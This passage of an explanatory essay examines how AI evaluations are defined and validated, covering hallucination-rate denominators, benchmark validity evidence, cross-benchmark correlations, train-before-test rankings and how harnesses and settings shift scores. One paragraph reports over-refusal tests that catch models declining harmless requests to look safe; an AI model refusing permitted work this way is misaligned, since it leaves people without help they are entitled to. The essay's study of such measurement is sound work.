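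Adversarial samples are the right choice for some purposes. Wallach and colleagues suggest them for developers who want to build tools that prevent demeaning output, because they need to see many failures. It is a mistake to report the failure rate from such a sample as if it described everyday use.

Typical use is hard to sample before a system's release because there are no logs. Queries borrowed from users of an older system may not match what people would type into the new one, since Wallach and colleagues point out that what people type depends on the replies they have just received. For example, a user might ask a follow-up question after a vague answer but not after a clear one. Some evaluators instead simulate users with another AI model, but they then have to show that the simulated users behave like real ones, which is another measurement problem.

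### Amounts need definitions too

Prevalence is an amount that ChatSearch's makers could express in several ways. If 0.4 percent of responses contain stereotypes and someone reads 100 responses a month, their chance of seeing at least one stereotype that month is 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 33 percent, provided every response carries the same independent risk. The company and a critic could therefore both be correct if the company reported one response in 250 and the critic reported one user in three.

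The "hallucination rate" of AI models causes this kind of confusion in practice. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of 6,000 factual questions by Artificial Analysis. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident. A model judge then sorts the replies into correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a), and the rate is:

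hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The rate is the share of questions on which the model guessed wrong, out of those it failed to answer correctly. On the others, it gave a partial answer or admitted that it didn't know. Because the denominator excludes correct answers, the rate is not the share of all answers that are false.

The two can differ widely. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting has the best accuracy, 79 percent. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, is 67, so it must have answered about 12 percent of the questions incorrectly. Dividing that by the 21 percent it didn't get right gives a hallucination rate of roughly 57 percent. A reader who mistook this rate for the share of all answers that are false would overestimate the model's errors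 almost fivefold.

The news article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* made this mistake when it defined the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54 percent and a hallucination rate of 88 percent, which under that definition would add up to 142 percent of answers. The correct denominator is the 46 percent of questions that the model did not answer correctly. It gave wrong answers to 88 percent of those, or about 40 percent of all questions. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives 14, close to the net score of 13 that the article reported.

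The choice of denominator can even change which model looks worse. Jackson and colleagues published accuracy and hallucination rates for GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, and Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model. The other figures here follow from those two:

| Amount | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers, as a share of all questions | 39% | 16% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of questions not answered correctly (the published rate) | 81% | 26% |
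| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 49% | 22% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of replies graded fully right or wrong | 56% | 58% |

By the published rate, GPT-5 hallucinates three times as much as Haiku, but when the models do answer, their answers are about equally likely to be wrong. Haiku's advantage is that it declines far more of the questions it can't answer. The published rate captures this well, which makes it useful to someone building a system that sends unanswered questions to a search engine. A user deciding whether to believe an answer needs the last row of the table instead.

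A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge either. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current version of the test, at 8 percent. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would have come fourth on their net score among the 36 they tested.

Comparisons between models are safest when the models have similar accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra hallucinated half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, with a rate of 51 percent compared with 92 percent. Many readers probably took this to mean that it gave about half as many false answers. That was roughly right, but only because the newer model's accuracy had not fallen.

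Other evaluators use the same phrase for different amounts. A chart from OpenAI on answers to real ChatGPT users, with web browsing on, gives two hallucination rates for each model: the share of individual claims that are incorrect, and the share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim. GPT-4o had a higher rate than the reasoning model o3 by claims (12.9 percent against 12.7) but a lower rate by responses (20.6 percent against 22.0). Chance might explain such small gaps, but o3's responses also contained more correct claims on average (7.7 against 6.8), and a response with more claims has more opportunities for error.

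The same chart puts the reasoning version of GPT-5 at 4.5 percent of claims and 4.8 percent of responses, while Jackson and colleagues give GPT-5 a rate of 81 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues' four elements make it possible to see why these figures don't contradict each other:

- Concept: OpenAI counted false statements. Artificial Analysis wanted to know whether a model recognises when it doesn't know something.
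- Population: OpenAI used ordinary ChatGPT traffic. Artificial Analysis chose questions that leading models find hard, and gave the models no tools.
- Instances: OpenAI examined claims and whole responses, and Artificial Analysis examined short answers to single questions.
- Amount: OpenAI divided by all claims or all responses, and Artificial Analysis only by the questions that the model didn't answer correctly.

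### What the framework leaves open

Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal lists what evaluators should specify but gives no guidance on how to do it. The ChatSearch team learns that it needs a sampling plan, but not whether to draw 500 responses or 50,000, or whether to sample some groups of users more heavily. It needs a statistician to make those choices and someone who knows the research on stereotypes to write the definition.

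The framework does not help anyone choose a question or interpret the answer either. If ChatSearch gives a million responses a day, a prevalence of 0.4 percent means 4,000 stereotyping responses daily. Whether this is tolerable depends on what they contain, who reads them and what the users would have found elsewhere. The team might also have picked the wrong problem. Even a perfectly specified measurement of stereotyping would not detect dangerous medical advice.

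An evaluator can also fill in the grid without settling much. Chouldechova and colleagues note that a complex definition or sampling plan may take several pages, but they don't set a minimum, so an evaluator could simply write "typical use" under population. Two careful teams could also complete the grid differently and end up with scores that nobody can compare, though readers could at least see which cells differed.

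The evidence that the framework improves evaluations is thin. Chouldechova and colleagues developed it using examples that included speech recognition, face verification and harmful depictions of social groups, and Wallach and colleagues show convincingly that missing definitions make scores hard to interpret. But neither paper reports a trial in which some teams used the framework and others didn't. Writing down the four elements would probably prevent errors such as presenting a red-teaming rate as everyday prevalence, but how often it would do so and how much staff time it would take are unknown.

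### Who gets to define the concept

*The Benchmark Trap* argues that a few elite institutions and well-funded companies hold most of the power to define what counts in AI, and that everyone else has to work with the results. The paper finds in benchmarking four of the five "faces of oppression" that the political philosopher Iris Marion Young described. Exploitation and marginalisation concern who profits from work on benchmarks and whose work goes unnoticed. The other two, powerlessness and cultural imperialism, bear directly on definitions. Powerlessness means taking part in a practice without any say over its terms. Cultural imperialism means that a dominant group's outlook becomes the norm, so that other outlooks seem partial or deficient.

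One of its cases is the measurement of toxic language. A widely used benchmark, RealToxicityPrompts, scores models' output with an automatic tool, Perspective API. The tool became the accepted way to classify toxicity despite its known biases, and developers used the benchmark in assessments of responsible AI. Large bodies of research therefore rest on one contested idea of toxic language, and most of the people whose speech the tool classifies had no part in choosing it.

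*The Benchmark Trap* uses Wallach and colleagues' levels to explain what many benchmarks lack, and accepts that science needs some shared standards. But it objects that better measurement can leave the same people in charge. An institution may invite outsiders to contribute and then adopt only the suggestions that fit its existing criteria. The paper favors community-led evaluations, designed for particular uses and places and repeated as circumstances change.

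Some of this argument rests on reasoning about incentives. A laboratory that wants a high score on a test made up mostly of Western facts has little reason to pay for data about other regions, so its models will be worse for those regions. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how much benchmarks influence what data laboratories collect, compared with the price of data or the location of paying customers.

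Wallach and colleagues' partial answer is that a written definition gives outsiders something to object to. They mention that in their own industry work, a list of patterns that demean people with disabilities had left out calling them "inspirational". Anyone who reads such a list can point out what is missing, but few people outside the engineering team could do so if the list existed only inside a trained classifier.

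*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same argument, gives hate speech as another example. One definition covers speech that promotes violence, and another covers speech that denies the basic standing of vulnerable groups. A calm essay arguing that some minority should lose the vote is hate speech only under the second definition. A score for "hate speech" doesn't show which definition the evaluator chose, whereas an evaluator who states the definition has to defend it.

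But people who can see a definition may still be unable to change it. Wallach and colleagues recommend consulting those whom a measurement affects, yet they also say busy readers can use the framework without talking to anyone. A company could publish its definition of demeaning text, receive a hundred objections and leave it unchanged. Publishing the definition would make the dispute clear, but the company would still decide the outcome. The framework has no rules about who takes part or who has the final say, and someone would have to add them to give outsiders real influence.

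Adcock and Collier's advice to scholars on choosing definitions is also useful for AI evaluation. They warn against treating a concept as infinitely flexible and against insisting that the word itself rules out every definition but one's own. Researchers should defend their choice with arguments tied to the purpose of the study. An evaluator who followed this advice would have to explain why a definition of toxicity suits, say, a children's homework tool, and could not justify it just by saying that everyone uses it.

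Local definitions also have a drawback, because if every community measures toxicity by its own definition, nobody can tell whether a model treats speakers of Swahili worse than speakers of English. The study of political participation suggests a compromise in which the definition stays the same and the procedure varies. Evaluators could agree that comparing a group to animals is demeaning, and let speakers of each language list the animals and phrases that people use as insults. This only works where the communities accept the shared definition. Where they don't, evaluators would have to report a separate score for each definition and not rank the scores.

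## Whether tests measure what they claim to measure

A written definition shows readers what an evaluator meant to measure, but the evaluator still needs evidence that the scores reflect it. Psychologists have long had this problem, because they cannot observe personality directly to check a test against it. AI researchers have adopted several kinds of evidence that psychologists use.

### Kinds of evidence

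Content evidence concerns whether a test's items represent everything the concept includes. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that people can handle on paper. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) points out that a benchmark built from such problems would not predict how language models do with larger numbers, which they struggle with.

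Convergent evidence comes from comparing tests of the same concept, which should rank models in a similar order. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compares model rankings on three mathematics benchmarks. GSM8K and GSM-plus-mini, which have a similar format, ranked models similarly. GSM8K and MathQA ranked them very differently, so at least one of those two must reflect something besides mathematical ability.

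Discriminant evidence comes from comparing tests of different concepts, whose results should not agree too closely. If a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests ranked the models in the same order as an arithmetic test, the refusal test might be measuring general ability instead of caution.

Predictive evidence links scores to outcomes outside the test. For example, scores on a coding benchmark should predict how often programmers accept a model's changes to their software.

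A test can do well on one of these checks and badly on another. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes a study in which Jung and colleagues gave language models psychological questionnaires designed for people. Models that scored high on sexism also tended to score high on racism, as the theory behind the questionnaires predicts. But the scores did not predict how the models ranked on matched practical tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions.

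### What benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark creators offer such evidence. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then screened out off-topic articles, leaving 522. Twenty-nine specialists read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

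For each paper, a reviewer answered a set of questions about the concept, the task, the scoring and the authors' claims. A second reviewer converted the answers to standard categories. To check consistency, the team had 46 of the papers reviewed twice and calculated a kappa statistic, which is 0 when reviewers agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The average was 0.524. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean the same answer about 76 percent of the time, so the percentages from the review are rough:

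- 78.2 percent of the papers defined the concept. The reviewers considered 47.8 percent of these definitions contested, which leaves about 41 percent of all the benchmarks with a widely accepted definition.
- 53.4 percent presented some evidence of validity.
- 35.2 percent compared the benchmark with others for similar concepts.
- Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks.
- 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

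The figure for evidence of validity is generous because it includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. The review covers only conference papers, so it may not describe the benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark authors. They should define the concept they want to measure, keep unrelated skills from affecting the score, and choose items that represent the whole task. They should explain the limits of any data they reuse, prepare for test questions to leak into training data, and compare models with statistical methods. They should also analyse the models' errors and justify the claim that the benchmark measures that concept.

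GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, shows what following this advice would involve. Its creators present it as a test of informal reasoning, but a model also has to understand the text and do the arithmetic. Bean and colleagues suggest accepting an expression such as 12 × 7 − 5 as an answer and having the scoring software calculate the result, so that a multiplication error doesn't count as a failure of reasoning. They also recommend keeping some questions secret. Models did markedly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because they had seen the originals in training. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of grade-school maths, but that anyone who treats it as a test of logical reasoning needs a better argument.

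### Comparing 56 benchmarks

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* looks for convergent and discriminant evidence on a large scale. The researchers ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept their authors said they measured. They excluded four saturated benchmarks and four on which answer formatting had distorted the rankings, which left 48.

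For each pair of benchmarks, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings of the models. The correlation is 1 when the rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

The team also examined individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, it fitted one formula that gave each AI model a single ability score for both tests, and another that gave it a separate score for each. It then compared how well the two formulas predicted answers it had held back. If the formula with separate scores predicts much better, the tests probably measure different things. The team rated the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

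The capability benchmarks agreed too closely to separate reasoning from knowledge. Reasoning tests ranked models similarly to one another, but their rankings were often just as close to those from knowledge and comprehension tests. Only summarization was distinct. Treating paired tests as measures of separate abilities improved predictions by an average of 0.011 for a reasoning test and a knowledge test, and by 0.016 for two reasoning tests. By this measure, two reasoning tests had slightly less in common than a reasoning test and a knowledge test. Correlations would therefore probably not settle whether GPQA Diamond tests knowledge or reasoning.

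Safety benchmarks with the same label often gave conflicting results. Many correlations within the refusal, bias and safety detection (recognising unsafe content) categories were close to zero or negative. A model could look fair on one bias test and unfair on another. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more closely with capability rankings than with one another.

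Tests of refusal and over-refusal did better. A refusal test checks whether a model declines dangerous requests, and an over-refusal test checks whether it also declines harmless ones. Models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal, and treating the two as separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.062, more than for any other pair of concepts. An inverse relationship this strong could also mean that both kinds of test measure a single tendency to refuse, which raises scores on one and lowers them on the other. The tests are still useful together, since they expose models that seem safe only because they refuse nearly everything.

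The team then looked more closely at a few benchmarks, including BBQ, a bias test made up of short, ambiguous stories. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The right answer is that the story doesn't say. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may reason badly. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95 percent interval from 0.07 to 0.23).

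BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model. A company that improved its model's reasoning might therefore report a better bias score even if the model stereotyped people as much as before.

Another benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, has a model predict whether people earn more than $50,000 from details such as their race, gender, age and education, then compares the predictions across groups. A model with more knowledge of real inequality may predict larger gaps and so score as less fair. Rankings on this benchmark correlated more strongly with knowledge tests than with other bias tests, and the correlation with knowledge tests was negative.

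Sometimes a benchmark's design affected rankings more than the concept it was meant to measure. Rankings on BBQ's gender questions resembled rankings on its race questions more than they resembled rankings on other benchmarks' gender questions. Across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept. When the team divided scoring formats only into those graded by a model judge and all others, a shared concept no longer predicted agreement. The team had adapted a 1959 method from the psychologists Campbell and Fiske, who warned that two tests can agree because they use the same method, even if they are supposed to measure different things.

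These results don't prove that the benchmarks with weak correlations are bad. The team gives the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up five signs. The signs need not correlate with one another, but the total is still useful. A concept like safety may also have several parts that vary independently. In that case, the label "safety" doesn't show which part a benchmark covers, and a narrower name, such as "refusal of requests for weapons instructions", would be more informative.

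### One capability or several

Strong correlations can also mislead. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. AI models likewise tend to improve at many tasks from one generation to the next, so scores on two benchmarks can rise together even if the benchmarks measure different abilities. The researchers who compared the 56 benchmarks acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability.

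Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined whether four "economic" benchmarks measure anything that a general score misses. These benchmarks are meant to represent paid professional work or the use of tools over many steps. Zhu used a copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from July 6, 2026. The main analysis covers 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, with scores on twelve benchmarks, including the four economic ones. Zhu adjusted the scores for release date. The hypotheses and thresholds were fixed before the data were analysed.

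The structural test used factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why scores rise and fall together. Each factor has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the variation it accounts for. With twelve benchmarks, the eigenvalues add up to 12. Zhu kept a factor only if its eigenvalue was larger than random data of the same size would usually produce.

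The largest eigenvalue was 9.53, above the random threshold of 1.79. The next was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so Zhu kept only one factor. Zhu still found one factor after removing the part of each score that release date could predict. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate group.

For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Each model's average on those eleven explained 77 percent of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors calculated from the same eleven benchmarks explained 81 percent. The difference in average squared error was 0.037, with a 95 percent interval from 0.019 to 0.055, so it was probably not due to chance.

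Three factors predict better than one average, which is compatible with the structural test finding only one factor. Suppose a school sets exams in twelve subjects. Pupils who do well in one subject usually do well in the others, so a structural test finds a single factor. But among pupils with the same average, those who are best at maths will probably do better in physics than those who are best at history. Marks by subject therefore help to predict the physics result, even if the differences are too small for the structural test to treat science as a separate ability.

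Both of Zhu's calculations can be correct. The structural test is hard to pass, especially with only 96 configurations, because a factor has to stand out from random noise across the whole table. The predictive test can detect a small amount of extra information that doesn't form a factor.

Three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better than an average did, by a slightly larger margin (0.048), so the extra information was not specific to the economic benchmarks. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors, so the test could not show whether the four contain information that the academic tests lack. The advantage of three factors over an average appeared with linear methods, which fitted the data best, but reversed with methods based on decision trees. Zhu's results are a good reason for leaderboards to publish a separate score for each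 benchmark, but weak evidence that economic benchmarks measure a distinct ability.

Zhu recommends that benchmark creators run both tests and report which ones their benchmark passes. A benchmark that passes neither is probably just another measure of general progress. Release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor, so a buyer who wants to know how current models differ will learn more by comparing models released around the same time.

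### Benchmark scores and real work

Neither of Zhu's tests used any outcome outside the leaderboard. Epoch AI used such an outcome when it gave models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it expects of its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why benchmark scores may not match performance on real work. Benchmark designers often prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on particular tests. Real work also requires a model to gather context and use tools.

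*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models in November. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, yet the two were roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

The index had been a better guide to the previous versions. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on it and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. In October both models averaged 65 percent on Epoch AI's own work. The overall scores still did not show how the models differed by subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record on the mathematics version of the index but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167.

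Two comparisons are too few to show how well the index predicts performance at work. It might predict performance well across all models and still not show which of the best two is better. Similarly, height is a great advantage in basketball but a poor guide to which of two professionals is better.

The answer also depends on whose work the evaluator samples. GDPx, a benchmark from the research and consulting firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance, law and biology. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, though they considered it bad at software engineering. A company whose work resembles Epoch AI's might therefore choose a different model than a chip design company would.

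### The case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and his colleagues defend benchmarks for the more limited purpose of ranking models. They hold that the rankings can be dependable even when the absolute scores mean little. A score of 80 percent on a maths test may not predict what a model can do in a classroom, but it may still show that the model is better at maths than one that scored 70.

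Benchmarks often rank the same models differently. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that one model family may seem better than another only because its developers trained it more on the kind of task in the test. Similarly, a student who has practised on past papers can beat a more able student who has never seen the format. The researchers propose training every model further on the same relevant data before testing it.

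Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, compared how 61 models ranked on 24 benchmarks with and without extra training before testing. Without the training, even benchmarks for similar skills gave contradictory rankings. After the training, the ranking on one benchmark carried over well to others. Within single model families, the rankings went from strong disagreement to almost perfect agreement.

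The table of scores also became nearly "rank one", Zhang and colleagues found. In a rank-one table, multiplying one number for the model by one number for the benchmark gives every score:

- score of model i on benchmark j = aᵢ × bⱼ

If multiplying one number per model by one positive number per benchmark reproduced the table of scores exactly, every benchmark would rank the models in the same order. This pattern supports using benchmarks to rank models, but it makes the benchmarks' names harder to justify. If one number per model is enough to reproduce the table, the scores provide no evidence that one test measures reasoning and another measures knowledge. The convergent evidence is therefore strong, but the scores fail to provide discriminant evidence.

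The pattern may also change as new kinds of models appear. Reynolds cites Krakauer's preliminary analysis of four benchmarks, in which a single dimension accounted for 92 percent of the variation between models in 2023 and 2024, but only 64 percent after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. Four benchmarks are too few to establish a second dimension, but the drop is large enough that the single ranking may not last.

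Wang and Heckel of the Technical University of Munich provide some independent support for training before testing. Their method trains a model on a single solved example, then has it practise on the test questions without the answer key. During practice, the training software rewards whichever answer the model gives most often. Afterwards, model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA were much more consistent. To check that the models weren't just adapting to particular questions, the researchers also trained them on half of a test and compared their scores on the two halves, which were almost the same.

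This kind of practice can change conclusions about AI progress. In published results, several versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, scored on average 27 points higher than the original after extra training in reasoning. When Wang and Heckel gave all the models the same practice, the gap almost disappeared. Much of the apparent improvement in reasoning therefore seems to have come from familiarity with the tests. One version, however, had learned from the output of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and kept its lead.

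Wang and Heckel also found a weakness in the original approach. A model's score after training depends heavily on which training data the evaluator chooses. When they trained one model on four different sets of reasoning problems, its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark varied by more than 16 percent. This doesn't overturn the rankings that Zhang and colleagues published, because they trained every model in a comparison on the same data.

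A ranking is enough when someone has to pick the best of several acceptable options. A researcher comparing two training methods mainly needs to know which works better, and a company that plans to adapt a model to its own data can use a ranking to decide where to start. Someone who will use a model unchanged should instead look at ordinary test results, which Zhang and colleagues agree are more useful for judging whether a model is ready to deploy.

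Other decisions depend on a threshold or on the size of a difference. Epoch AI's results put Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, but a manager who knew only their ranking would not know that both fell short of the standard for staff. A government that wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon gains little from learning that a rival model is more capable. A buyer can't decide whether the better of two models is worth twice the price without knowing how much better it is.

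### From a benchmark to a decision

Even a dependable ranking can lead to a bad choice if the test differs from the situation where people will use the model. Reynolds uses "projectibility" for whether the evidence justifies extending a result from observed cases to unobserved ones.

Suppose a model does well on legal questions that come with all the relevant texts. This result fits the claim that the model is good at legal reasoning, and it fits equally well with the narrower claim that the model is good at answering legal questions when someone supplies the texts. Both claims predict the same result for every question in the test, so more questions of the same kind would not show which is right. They predict different results when a lawyer asks the model to find the current law.

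People who rely on benchmarks often need to make several inferences in a row. They may use a benchmark score to infer the quality of a draft, then use that to infer the quality of the memo after a lawyer has reviewed it. Reynolds' main argument is that separate studies can support each inference without supporting the whole chain.

In one of Reynolds' invented examples, a model answers 90 percent of benchmark questions correctly, and lawyers catch 99 percent of the made-up citations in an application's drafts. But the application may also leave out an important court case, an error that the benchmark doesn't test for and the lawyers haven't been told to look for. If this happens in 20 percent of drafts, a fifth of the final memos will be defective, even though both figures are correct.

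Something similar has happened with commercial legal research tools, which companies advertised as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. Reynolds cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, who found hallucinations in more than 17 percent of responses from tools by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The companies had based a claim about the tools' output on how the tools worked, without publishing evidence connecting the two.

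A chain can fail even when the studies match perfectly. Suppose that systems with higher benchmark scores produce fewer defective drafts, and that lawyers catch 90 percent of the defective drafts overall. Reynolds points out that the better systems may make mistakes that are harder to spot, such as leaving out a case, while the weaker ones invent citations that any reviewer would notice. These numbers are invented to show the effect:

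| | Higher-scoring system | Lower-scoring system | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Defective drafts | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Defective drafts that lawyers catch and correct | 58 | 392 | 450 |
| Defective final memos | 42 | 8 | 50 |

The higher-scoring system leads to 42 defective memos and the other to 8, whereas applying the overall 90 percent to each system would predict 10 and 40. The benchmark correctly ranked the systems by draft quality, but the lower-scoring system leads to better memos.

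In probability notation, let B be the benchmark score, D the state of the draft and Z the state of the final memo. The prediction requires:

- P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) × P(D | B), adding over the possible states of the draft

The study of the lawyers provides only P(Z | D), which averages over all the systems. It can replace P(Z | D, B) if the benchmark score gives no further information about the final memo once we know the state of the draft. In this example the score does give further information, because the lawyers catch 98 percent of one system's defective drafts and 58 percent of the other's.

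Reynolds recommends that evaluators compare five features of the studies they want to connect: the system tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. This would expose the problem with the missing court cases, because the two studies measured different outcomes, but not the problem in the table, where all five features match. To find the problem in the table, evaluators need to know what kinds of mistakes each system makes and which ones reviewers tend to miss.

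A law firm can avoid much of this difficulty by testing the whole procedure on its own work. In another of Reynolds' invented examples, a firm will accept defects in no more than 3 percent of reviewed memos. It tries one system on 200 requests about termination clauses and finds one defective memo, which supports using the system for such requests. On 200 requests about notice periods it finds 18, so it rules out that use. The firm hasn't shown that the benchmark predicts memo quality, because it tested only one system, but it no longer needs the benchmark for this decision. It might still use the benchmark to choose which systems to try.

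## How settings and scoring change a result

In 2023, followers of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of downloadable models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA 65B had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to the harness, the code that runs the test. The leaderboard used a harness from the non-profit EleutherAI, while Meta had adapted the code of the Berkeley team that created MMLU. LLaMA 65B scored 48.8 percent with EleutherAI's harness, 63.6 with the Berkeley code and 63.7 with a third version of the test, part of Stanford's HELM.

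All three programs used the same questions and put five solved examples before each one. Their prompts differed only slightly. EleutherAI's left out a line naming the subject, for instance, and added the word "Choices". The programs differed more in what they counted as an answer:

- The Berkeley code compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest.
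- HELM had the model write its answer, and gave no credit for anything except the right letter.
- EleutherAI's harness calculated the probability of each complete option, the letter followed by the full text, and took the most probable.

Suppose a model gives the right letter a higher probability than the other three, but gives the word "Zygote" an even higher one. Its answer counts as correct under the Berkeley code but wrong under HELM. Under EleutherAI's method, a long correct option can lose to a short wrong one unless the harness adjusts for length, because the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

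| Model | Berkeley code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

No simple correction would convert one column into another, because EleutherAI's harness lowered the strong models' scores, raised the weak ones' and put Falcon 40B ahead of LLaMA 65B. Guessing earns 25 percent on a test with four options, so Falcon 7B seems to perform near chance with the Berkeley code and a fair amount above it with EleutherAI's. Volunteers soon rewrote EleutherAI's version to match the original, so even "MMLU, EleutherAI harness" is ambiguous without a version number.

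### Items and prompts

A repeat run of a benchmark can go wrong by using different questions from the original. Batzner and colleagues repeated fourteen HELM benchmarks on three older open models and compared the results with the official records, item by item. On the product-matching benchmark, a change in row order had given the repeat run different questions, but both runs still had 1,000 items with the same identification numbers. The team noticed the difference because it matched the items by their text. Anyone who had matched them by number would have unknowingly compared answers to unrelated questions.

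Many chatbots receive a system prompt along with the user's question, a set of standing instructions that the user doesn't see. The French government's arena, where people compare chatbots in French, at first ran open-weight models without a system prompt, while proprietary models typically came with their developers' default instructions. *compar:IA* (2026) acknowledges that this may have disadvantaged the open models. One of them, Chocolatine, needed a custom system prompt to perform comparably.

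### Sampling, effort and servers

Temperature settings make some results vary from run to run. On WikiFact, a HELM test of factual knowledge with the temperature set to 1, Batzner and colleagues' scores for individual items matched the official ones about 92 percent of the time. If a model has probability p of getting an item right, two independent runs agree on it with probability:

- p² + (1 − p)²

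With p = 0.04, this comes to 92 percent. Random sampling could therefore explain the mismatches without a fault in either run. Agreement of 92 percent is also less impressive than it sounds, because two runs that nearly always fail will nearly always agree. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token, removes most of the randomness, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that answers can still vary because of how a provider groups requests into batches.

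More reasoning effort usually raises both the score and the cost, as it did across the five settings at which Artificial Analysis ran Claude Fable 5.1. On a coding benchmark with 196 checkpoints in Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra passed 16.3 percent at extra-high effort and 14.8 percent at medium. The extra-high run passed three more checkpoints and cost nearly three times as much ($3.87 per checkpoint against $1.33). The runs also used different versions of the scaffold, so effort may not account for the whole difference.

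Companies that serve the same open-weight model don't all run it the same way. Some use quantization, which stores the model's internal numbers with less precision to save memory. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services offering gpt-oss-120B and found that the best and worst were 4.8 points apart on a combined quality score and 9.5 points apart on AIME 2025. Part of each gap is probably due to chance, because the highest and lowest of 19 noisy scores would differ even if the services were identical.

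The software that runs a model can also change its score. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored ten percentage points lower on GSM8K with Ollama, a program for running models locally, than with the reference software. The ranking of the models still stayed the same in 19 of 20 combinations of software and benchmark, because most of the models' scores were already far apart. The software often changed more individual answers than the difference in accuracy suggested, since two runs can get different questions right and still have the same score.

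An outsider can partly check whether a service is running the model it advertises. One approach is to collect answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then test statistically whether both sets could have come from the same model, as *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) explains. *DiFR* (2025) compared about 500,000 tokens from each of several providers of Llama 3.1 8B with a reference copy. Groq came close to the reference, and others diverged more. A large divergence doesn't prove that a provider has degraded the model, because it can have a harmless cause, such as a different template for formatting the conversation.

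The International Network suggests a simpler check, comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large discrepancy. This catches broken setups, but evaluators should investigate surprisingly high scores as carefully as low ones. Otherwise they will keep correcting their results towards the developer's number.

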